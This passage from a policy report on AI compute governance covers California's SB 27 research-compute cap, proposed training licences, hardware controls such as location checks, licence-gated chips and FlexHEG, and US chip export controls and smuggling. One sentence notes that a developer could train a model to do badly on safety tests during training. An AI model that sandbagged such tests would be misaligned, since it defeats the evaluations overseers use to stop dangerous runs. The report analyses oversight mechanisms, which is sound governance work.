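*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors do this for all frontier companies. The auditors would have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company is not using other chips they cannot see.

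The second check matters because hidden chips can change the share doing research. In the example above, the developer reports that 400,000 of its million chips do research, or 40%. If it also has 100,000 hidden chips doing research, the true share is 500,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 45%. Auditors could verify every chip on the company's list and still miss the violation.

The first check is difficult too, partly because SB 27 would count operations and let each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues expect developers to pick the method and the division of chips between tasks that make their research share look smallest. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. A company might use half of its H100s for research in 16-bit and the other half to serve customers in 8-bit. Research would then take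 up 50% of its compute if counted by chips, but only a third if counted by peak operations.

Lifland argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs this kind of verification. To enforce a deployment lag, auditors must know that no internal job is running a restricted model. They must also check that the company isn't getting the same research done through a version it sells to customers, or through another company's model. Even a rule requiring approval before each training run would fail if the developer could train on unmonitored chips.

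Lifland also wants auditors to look beyond training runs. If a government delays only the runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Progress may then come in a burst once the government approves a run, or a rival may steal the improvements. A cap that includes experiments could therefore slow development more than a permit for large runs alone, although auditors would need to see far more of what a company does.

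### Arguments over SB 27

Supporters say that a company that slows down alone puts itself at too great a disadvantage. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the press conference launching the bill that companies mostly neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. A limit on all the leading companies would reduce that disadvantage, at least among those the bill covers.

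Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think that, on a very optimistic view, it could delay AI development by about a year. Researchers could use the time for safety work, and governments could use it to negotiate a longer slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also supports the bill. In *RTFB* (2026), he admits that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been reason enough to oppose something similar, but he now thinks waiting is too dangerous.

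Lifland and colleagues still criticize the bill's details. They worry most that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They think algorithms may be improving so fast that a new model below this threshold could already outperform the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. That would require much faster progress than the doubling every nine months cited earlier, at which six months of better algorithms are worth only about 1.6 times as much compute. The exemption matters less if progress is still near that rate, but it could make the lag ineffective if AI systems have already greatly sped up research.

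A company might also avoid the bill by keeping its spending on models above 10^25 FLOP under $1 billion, or by letting a startup do research with its models and then using the results. The paper also favors a clearer definition of the deployment lag and raises the concern that civil penalties without criminal ones may be too weak.

Timing is another problem. One author gives even odds that AI systems will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits would start. An April start is itself ambitious, because the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January and a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

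Other objections concern the cap itself. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about using a fraction of compute as the measure. One difficulty is that a fraction favours companies with many customers, even though companies with fewer may be no more dangerous. With a cap of 40%, a company that uses 600,000 chips to serve customers can use 400,000 for research, while one that needs 60,000 for customers can use 40,000.

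Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bill protects the biggest companies from competition. This charge looks weak, because the limits apply to those companies and not to their smaller rivals. A more serious objection is that spending and compute are poor guides to what a model will do. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

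Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft yet.

### Does any law require a licence to train?

No law described above requires a licence to train an AI model, and neither does SB 27 or AB 1. The US government does require licences to export certain AI chips, but a developer that already has the chips can use them without seeking permission.

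China requires something closer to a licence, but for release rather than training. A company must pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public.

In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead require developers to take part in a federal testing programme and forbid them from deploying advanced systems if they did not. Developers that broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

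SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have set conditions for training without requiring anyone's approval. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. According to a California State Assembly analysis, operators of computing clusters would also have had to check their customers' identities and be able to cut off resources used to train an advanced model. This would have given cloud companies a direct role in controlling access, a role that SB 53 left out.

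AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would restore some of the state's power over training. It would amend SB 53 and, according to Mowshowitz, lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. All frontier developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. They would also have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger.

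Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A developer could start a run without permission, but evaluators inside the company might notice a dangerous run early enough for the state to stop it with this emergency power.

Some legislators would rather ban certain kinds of AI development. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a plan for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Mowshowitz lists SB 11 as an outright moratorium. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

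Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports a proposal to add criminal liability for developers whose models escape human control, but prosecutors could act only after the escape.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a federal power to block unsafe models, a duty of care for AI companies, and limits on state laws. The talks also included a role for federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). If the power to block models covered only releases, it would not prevent a training run.

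## How can access to computing power be blocked, and what works now?

A cloud company can already block a training run by refusing to rent out the chips, but this doesn't stop a developer that owns its chips. Researchers have therefore also proposed building controls into the chips, though few of these controls exist as working products.

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern AI compute through hardware. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify what developers claim about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each on a four-tier scale of readiness. Some fall into two tiers because a simple version is closer to ready than a secure one.

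| Tier | Meaning | Ways to monitor or verify | Ways to enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | A working system or functional prototype exists | Cloud companies' usage records; software that recognises AI training when customers cooperate; power monitoring; trade data; inspections | Refusal by cloud companies; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Engineers have work to do, but need no basic research | Know-your-customer checks; location checks by software; a chip registry; attestation (signed statements by a chip about itself) with commercial products | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; full control of chipmaking supplies |
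| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip; attestation that could withstand a hostile state; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG | Off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licensing that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Approval of each run by several parties | Limits on links between chips, built into the chip |

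Ansari alone assigned the ratings, judging from published work and choosing the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies may have made further progress that they haven't published.

### Refusal by cloud companies

When a developer asks to rent chips, a cloud company can refuse, limit the number, or later suspend the developer's account, which also stops any running jobs. Ansari cites research by Heim and colleagues, who rate this approach as "highly feasible" and already widely used.

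Cloud companies need know-your-customer checks to enforce a rule on AI development, similar to the checks banks use to prevent money laundering. They check who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. If the customer won't answer, or the answers aren't credible, the company refuses access to the chips.

The company also needs to notice when a customer approaches a compute threshold. It already records which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing and fraud detection. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim propose that the company add up these chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. It would not need to see the customer's code or data.

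An H100 at 50% utilisation performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. If the company set a warning at every quarter of that total, a customer with 100,000 H100s would trigger the warnings at the times shown in the table.

| Share of the threshold | Chip-hours | Days since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 14 million | 6 |
| 50% | 28 million | 12 |
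| 75% | 42 million | 18 |
| 100% | 56 million | 23 |

After a warning, the company could ask what the customer is doing and suspend the account if it got no good answer. Chip-hours alone don't prove that the customer is training a large model, because running a popular chatbot also takes millions of them. Software can often distinguish training from running a chatbot, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

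Customers can also split a run among several cloud companies. A customer that divided the 56 million chip-hours equally among four companies would only just reach the first warning at each. To catch this, cloud companies would have to share information, which Ansari sees as the main difficulty with know-your-customer checks. Banks have the same problem with customers who break a large payment into small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest learning from the Financial Action Task Force, whose member countries agree on common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance.

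Even if cloud companies in one country shared information perfectly, a customer could move to a provider in a country with no such rules. A company that trains models in its own data centres would have to block its own access to computing power.

### A licence to train

No law described earlier requires a licence to train, but a legislature could introduce that requirement and make cloud companies and other data-centre operators enforce it. A developer would tell the regulator how large a run it planned and where. An operator would have to see the licence before providing more than a set number of chips, and would cut the developer off at the licensed total. An operator that supplied an unlicensed run would face a penalty. Ansari thinks this kind of licensing could be deployed now if it relies on reports, because it would need no new hardware.

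The United States has recently introduced something close to this for certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

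"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 16-bit work has a rating of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, these chips would need about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of frontier training.

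An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites if it runs those sites as one network. The rule also covers chips that arrived for another purpose if the operator later uses them to serve these customers above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. Such renting was largely legal before the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the earlier position to 2009, when BIS concluded that its export controls did not cover providing cloud computing.

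The rule is much narrower than a general licence to train. It depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much compute it gets, and American developers need no permission. But operators have duties similar to those a training licence would impose. They have to know their customers, add up their compute, and make sure a licence is in place before providing more. The rule is too new for us to know how well operators will do this.

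A general licence would also need a careful definition of a training run. Ansari reviews research on how developers can get a more capable model without officially doing a larger run. They can fine-tune an existing model, use a larger model to train a smaller one, expand a model after its first training, or let a finished model use more compute each time it answers. A law that counts only the main run will miss all of these methods.

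If a developer owns the data centre, the regulator would have to send inspectors. Inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff and can't cover a site continuously. A developer with enough chips could finish a run between two visits, which is the main reason to put the control in the chip.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. In the check described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

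If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within a circle of 1,500 kilometres around the server. Measurements from several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or just have a poor connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location when it can't rule that out, although an honest owner would then have to prove where the chip was in some other way.

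When a chip fails the location check, the usual response would be an investigation. A stricter system would switch the chip off until its location was confirmed, but this is further from being ready.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a central system that checks chips' locations by measuring signal delay, with inspectors following up suspicious results. One body would know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and an independent company would run the servers. An earlier estimate cited by Ansari put the cost at under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. CSET calls the cost of a full system feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that location checks have serious, under-examined shortcomings.

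Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the US to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Location checks are therefore no longer just a proposal, but coverage is still low, given that a single site can have as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. Nvidia also continues to send people to customers' sites.

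The chip industry has resisted a legal requirement for location checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could do what the bill requires. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays this from an interview in MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, so his account is weak evidence. Nvidia's decision to require its own software is stronger evidence that some form of location check is practical, though a tool designed for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

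Location checks can keep chips in countries where a regulator has power over their owners, but they can't show what a chip is computing. A developer that trained a forbidden model in an approved data centre would therefore pass every check.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Offline licensing would make the chip itself enforce the rule. "Offline" means that the chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. Combining the designs that O’Gara and colleagues describe, it would work as follows:

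1. A regulator issues a digital licence for a certain amount of computing and signs it with a secret key. The licence names one chip and has a serial number.
2. The chip checks the signature. It rejects the licence if it belongs to another chip or if the serial number shows that it is an old one.
3. A meter on the chip counts down the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

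Ansari describes a version from the research institute RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need more than six years, instead of 23 days, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

The size of the allowance determines how quickly a regulator could stop a run by withholding the next licence. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a week, three times the EU threshold. If each licence covered a week of work, a developer could do that much computation before the chips slowed down. Daily licences would reduce the amount to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the regulator would have to issue 100,000 licences a day for this one cluster.

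The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, data transfers or time. James Petrie, who has worked out one design in detail, favours counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. They are fairly easy to count and harder to falsify, and they give a good estimate of how many operations the chip has performed.

Petrie's design spreads the control over thousands of small security blocks. Each has its own allowance and controls an essential part of the chip's circuit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops that part and the chip no longer works properly. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that a block would need more than 40,000 once designers add enough protection against attack.

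Some parts of a licensing chip already exist. Intel has sold licences that unlock extra functions on its processors, and many computers will not start unless their basic software has a valid signature. The H100 also has counters that track its operations and power use. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the least secure, because Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults. Ansari found no complete licensing chip that anyone had manufactured and tested against physical attack.

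Even a secure licence would control only how much a chip computes. A developer given a large allowance for serving its customers could use it for a forbidden training run. The regulator would therefore also need some control over how many chips work together, or over which jobs they run.

### Limits on linking chips

Chips that train a frontier model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. One way to prevent large runs is therefore to sell chips in fixed groups, or pods. Chips within a pod can communicate at full speed, but the connection to anything outside is slow. Ansari mentions a proposal from a BIS request for comments to limit outside connections to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A pod of 1,000 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10^26 FLOP on its own.

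O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only an authority such as a regulator can raise the cap. If the regulator lowers it, the chips limit or cut their connections. This is more flexible than a fixed pod, where a broken chip is hard to replace.

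Chipmakers could enforce either limit by encrypting all data that leaves a chip and giving the key only to authorised partners. When O'Gara and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the H100 could encrypt its connection to the host computer but probably needed extra hardware to encrypt the faster links between chips.

The main doubt about these limits is whether training will keep needing fast connections. Ansari cites reports of startups training models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using computers on different continents. These models are small by current standards, and it was unclear from the reports whether the method could keep pace with frontier models. If it can, pods would lose much of their value, while licences and location checks would be less affected. No one has published a connection limit that would stop frontier training without restricting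 scientific computing, which is partly why Ansari places on-chip limits in the speculative tier.

### A second processor that checks the job

The most ambitious design, FlexHEG, would check what a chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check them against a set of rules and block the chip if it broke one.

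Suppose a run above 10^26 FLOP needs a licence. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and exchange signed counts with the others in the cluster. When the total for a model reached the threshold, the processors would check for a valid licence and stop the run if there was none. Unlike a simple allowance, this would leave the same chips free to serve customers.

Other rules could require safety tests during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. Petrie and colleagues concede that a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, which is an unsolved problem.

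Regulators could change the rules through software updates. For example, the guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or else block the chip. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

FlexHEG depends heavily on attestation. The H100 can already sign statements about itself, but in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia's system did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include frontier runs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this, and Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. AI companies want such products to protect their models from theft, so commercial demand may fund some of the parts a regulator would need. Attestation only provides information, so blocking a run also requires a component that stops working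 when the signed statement is missing or wrong.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. Ansari notes that it is also unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip.

### Requiring several signatures

In all these systems, whoever holds the signing key decides which chips work. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies the same kind of licence to AI agents already in use, treats control of the key as a basic question of trust. A regulator could hold the key, or several parties could each hold part of it.

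For training runs, this would work a bit like the rule that two people must agree to launch a nuclear weapon. Suppose five governments each have a key and the chips need three signatures. A developer submits its plan, each government reviews it, and the run can start only once three have signed.

If all five governments had to sign, any one of them could block every large run in the world, including a rival's safe one. If three signatures were enough, three governments could approve each other's runs and block the other two's. Designers would also have to decide what happens if a government doesn't reply. Ansari found no prototype and rates the idea as speculative.

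### What an international treaty would need

A national regulator can do a lot with the tools in the top tier, because it can punish a cloud company that lies or serves a customer it should have refused. A government is less likely to trust reports from companies in a rival country, and would want evidence that the rival could not fake.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Counting FLOP on the chip, FlexHEG, off-switches and proof of training are all in the "requires R&D" tier. For proof of training, a developer saves copies of the weights during a run so that an inspector can later repeat parts of it and compare the results. Approval by several parties, which is mainly useful for treaties, is in the speculative tier. New chips would also take years to design and spread.

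Inspections of data centres and controls on the machines and materials for making chips also suit a treaty, and are available much sooner. A treaty could therefore begin without special chips, but inspectors would need a lot of access. Petrie and colleagues point out that states may not want to reveal so much to a rival, partly because it could help the rival catch up. FlexHEG is meant to solve this by reporting, for instance, that a run stayed below a threshold without giving its exact size.

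Ansari recommends starting with national rules that use existing tools, then adding agreements between pairs of countries, and then a wider treaty. Meanwhile, governments should fund research on the missing technology but not pass laws that depend on it before it works.

### How secure the chips would have to be

Most computer security protects a device's owner from outsiders. Here the owner may be the one trying to break the rule, and it has the chip in its own building. How much protection the chip needs depends on who owns it.

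Deterring an ordinary company mostly requires making cheating more expensive than complying. Ansari thinks current techniques, such as chips that run only signed software, are good enough for this in principle. Stopping a well-funded criminal group in a country with weak law enforcement would require stronger physical protection than current AI chips have. RAND assesses that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

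No protection is likely to be perfect against a government with its own chip laboratories. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to be, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works on a similar basis. A government might manage to alter a few chips, but a frontier training run needs thousands, and altering that many one by one would be extremely expensive. The supply chain needs protection too, because a flaw introduced during manufacturing could affect every chip.

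Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to withstand tampering even by states. The enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys if anyone tried to open it, and could also disable the chip permanently. This tamper response would have to be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They also want the whole design to be public so that every country could check it for hidden weaknesses.

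Evidence of tampering is enough if someone will inspect the chips and can punish the owner. But stopping a government that doesn't care about getting caught requires chips that resist tampering.

### Privacy, power and cost

Any of these controls would reveal something about what people do with their chips. Companies worry about trade secrets, and a government could use the information for surveillance. The simplest solution is to collect less information. A cloud company can count chip-hours without reading a customer's data, and a location check only needs to show roughly where a chip is. This works less well for rules about how a developer trains a model, because the regulator then needs to know more about the training run. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

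Concentrated power is a harder problem. A government that could switch off chips around the world could use that power against a rival or a political opponent. Large AI companies might also persuade a regulator to withhold licences from smaller competitors. Countries that import their chips, mostly American designs, have good reason to object. For this reason, Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative, even though the technology requires only research and development.

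Supporters reply that several governments could share the key. This would make it harder for one of them to abuse it, but nobody has worked out in detail how sharing would work, and the example with five governments shows that a group could still abuse it. FlexHEG's regular updates create a similar risk, since whoever issues them could stop a country's chips by withholding the next one. The comparison with the nuclear agency offers only limited reassurance, because the agency cannot switch off anyone's reactors.

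O'Gara and colleagues make a different argument for controls on chips. If the US could verify where its chips were and disable those in forbidden places, it might not need to extend export controls to more countries. Some buyers would then have to choose between a chip with controls and no chip at all. They might well prefer the chip with controls, though that would not make the controls fair.

The materials look cheap next to the price of an AI chip, but operating the chips could cost much more. A sealed enclosure makes cooling and repairs harder, and even rare false alarms could repeatedly interrupt a run on thousands of chips. Some developers also keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, which makes online location checks difficult. Nobody can estimate these costs reliably until someone builds the hardware and tests it in a large cluster.

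Controls that need new hardware also do little about the chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees, although engineers may be able to add some functions to them. For those chips, a regulator would still depend on cloud companies, location software and inspectors.

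## What have chip export controls shown about blocking and punishing?

US controls on AI chip exports are the largest real test so far of both blocking and punishing. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and anyone who ships them without one risks a fine or prison. The first of these rules dates from October 2022, so there is now some evidence of how many chips reach China without a licence and how long it takes to punish violators.

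### How the licence works

Exporters need a licence to sell chips whose performance is above certain limits. The exporter tells BIS, the US export control agency, who the buyer is and what the chips are for, and BIS approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. The requirement continues after the first sale, so someone in Singapore who wants to send the chips on to China needs a licence too. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan.

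Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is more.

These penalties may not be enough to deter a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a deal in which about 2,000 chips sold for $103 million, though they would have cost around $50 million from the manufacturer. Ignoring other costs, the gain is about $53 million. If BIS valued the transaction at the manufacturer's price, the largest civil fine would be about $100 million, and the expected fine would exceed the gain only if the chance of paying it were above about 53%. Epoch AI guesses that only about a quarter of smuggled computing power is discovered. The possibility of prison makes the threat much stronger for people in the United States, but many brokers are in China,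 where selling these chips is legal.

The licence also depends on things officials find hard to check. As Ansari points out, the controls rely on someone to verify how a buyer uses the chips, notice when a middleman sends them elsewhere, and keep restricted companies from renting the same computing power. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

### From the first ban to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and the US government tightened it a year later. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government required a licence to export them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

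The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

The US has since loosened its policy on chip sales to China. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. In January 2026, a BIS rule allowed officials to consider licences case by case for chips up to the H200's level. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to one million chips.

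BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. U.S. records list these chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

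China also had to approve the imports, and in August it allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

The rule of 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that middlemen there will pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

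### The Chip Security Act

Congress is now close to tightening the controls further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the bill behind the dispute between Representative Foster and the chip industry over location checks. It would require some way to track advanced chips after export. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. These options differ a lot in strength, since a company secretly diverting chips could also sign a false statement.

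*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the House had put the bill into its final version of the annual defence act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. With White House support, Nvidia had successfully lobbied a year earlier to remove a similar measure from the defence act. The bills gained support after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

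### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate adjusts for speed, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and roughly as much as the US developer xAI had at the time.

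Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate combines two calculations. The first is based on chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations that together allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

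The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that investigators and journalists find. Suppose the known cases include 130,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. If 80% of smuggling is found, the true total is about 160,000. If 25% is found, it is 520,000, and if 10% is found, it is 1.3 million. Epoch AI considers this range of detection rates plausible. Its middle value of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

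The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China, estimated at 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The supply-chain method gives a median of 530,000, and the market method gives 700,000.

Two earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s for sale, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement adds only limited support, because ChinaTalk started from the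 CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market method from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with substantial smuggling.

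Smuggled chips may be split among many buyers, so even a large total may not be available for a single training run. One Chinese seller described an order of 2,000 chips, and another said companies usually bought 200 or 300 at a time. At 50% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would take about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^26. To train a frontier model, a buyer would have to combine many such orders or find a much larger supplier.

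Lawful sales could also exceed smuggling. BIS approved 879,000 chips for sale in six months, almost twice the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. If most of the approved chips ship, the main gap in the controls will be sales that the US government deliberately allowed.

### The prosecutions

Prosecutors' three cases in 2025 were fairly small, involving fewer than 4,000 chips in total. They charged people connected with ALX Solutions, which Epoch AI links to about 1,600 H100s, and others in Florida in a case involving 400 older A100s. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in the third case, in which 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

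A far bigger case became public in March 2026. AP's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over shipments in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, $2.5 billion of servers went to a company that then sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates this at about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. A single buyer with all of these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days.

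On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case and linked it to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The executive allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of any in the charges.

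The new charges may also affect the smuggling estimates. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and in April Epoch AI treated them as separate cases with different suppliers. If both cases include some of the same servers, those servers are counted twice and the total for known cases is too high.

According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Huang told senators that Nvidia finds diversion hard to control because the culprit is likely to be its "customer's customer's customer".

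Once officials suspect a buyer, they can quickly stop further sales without waiting for a conviction. BIS put Supermicro's shipments to the alleged go-between on hold long before prosecutors made the charges public. The hold could not affect servers already in China.

### How long the penalties took
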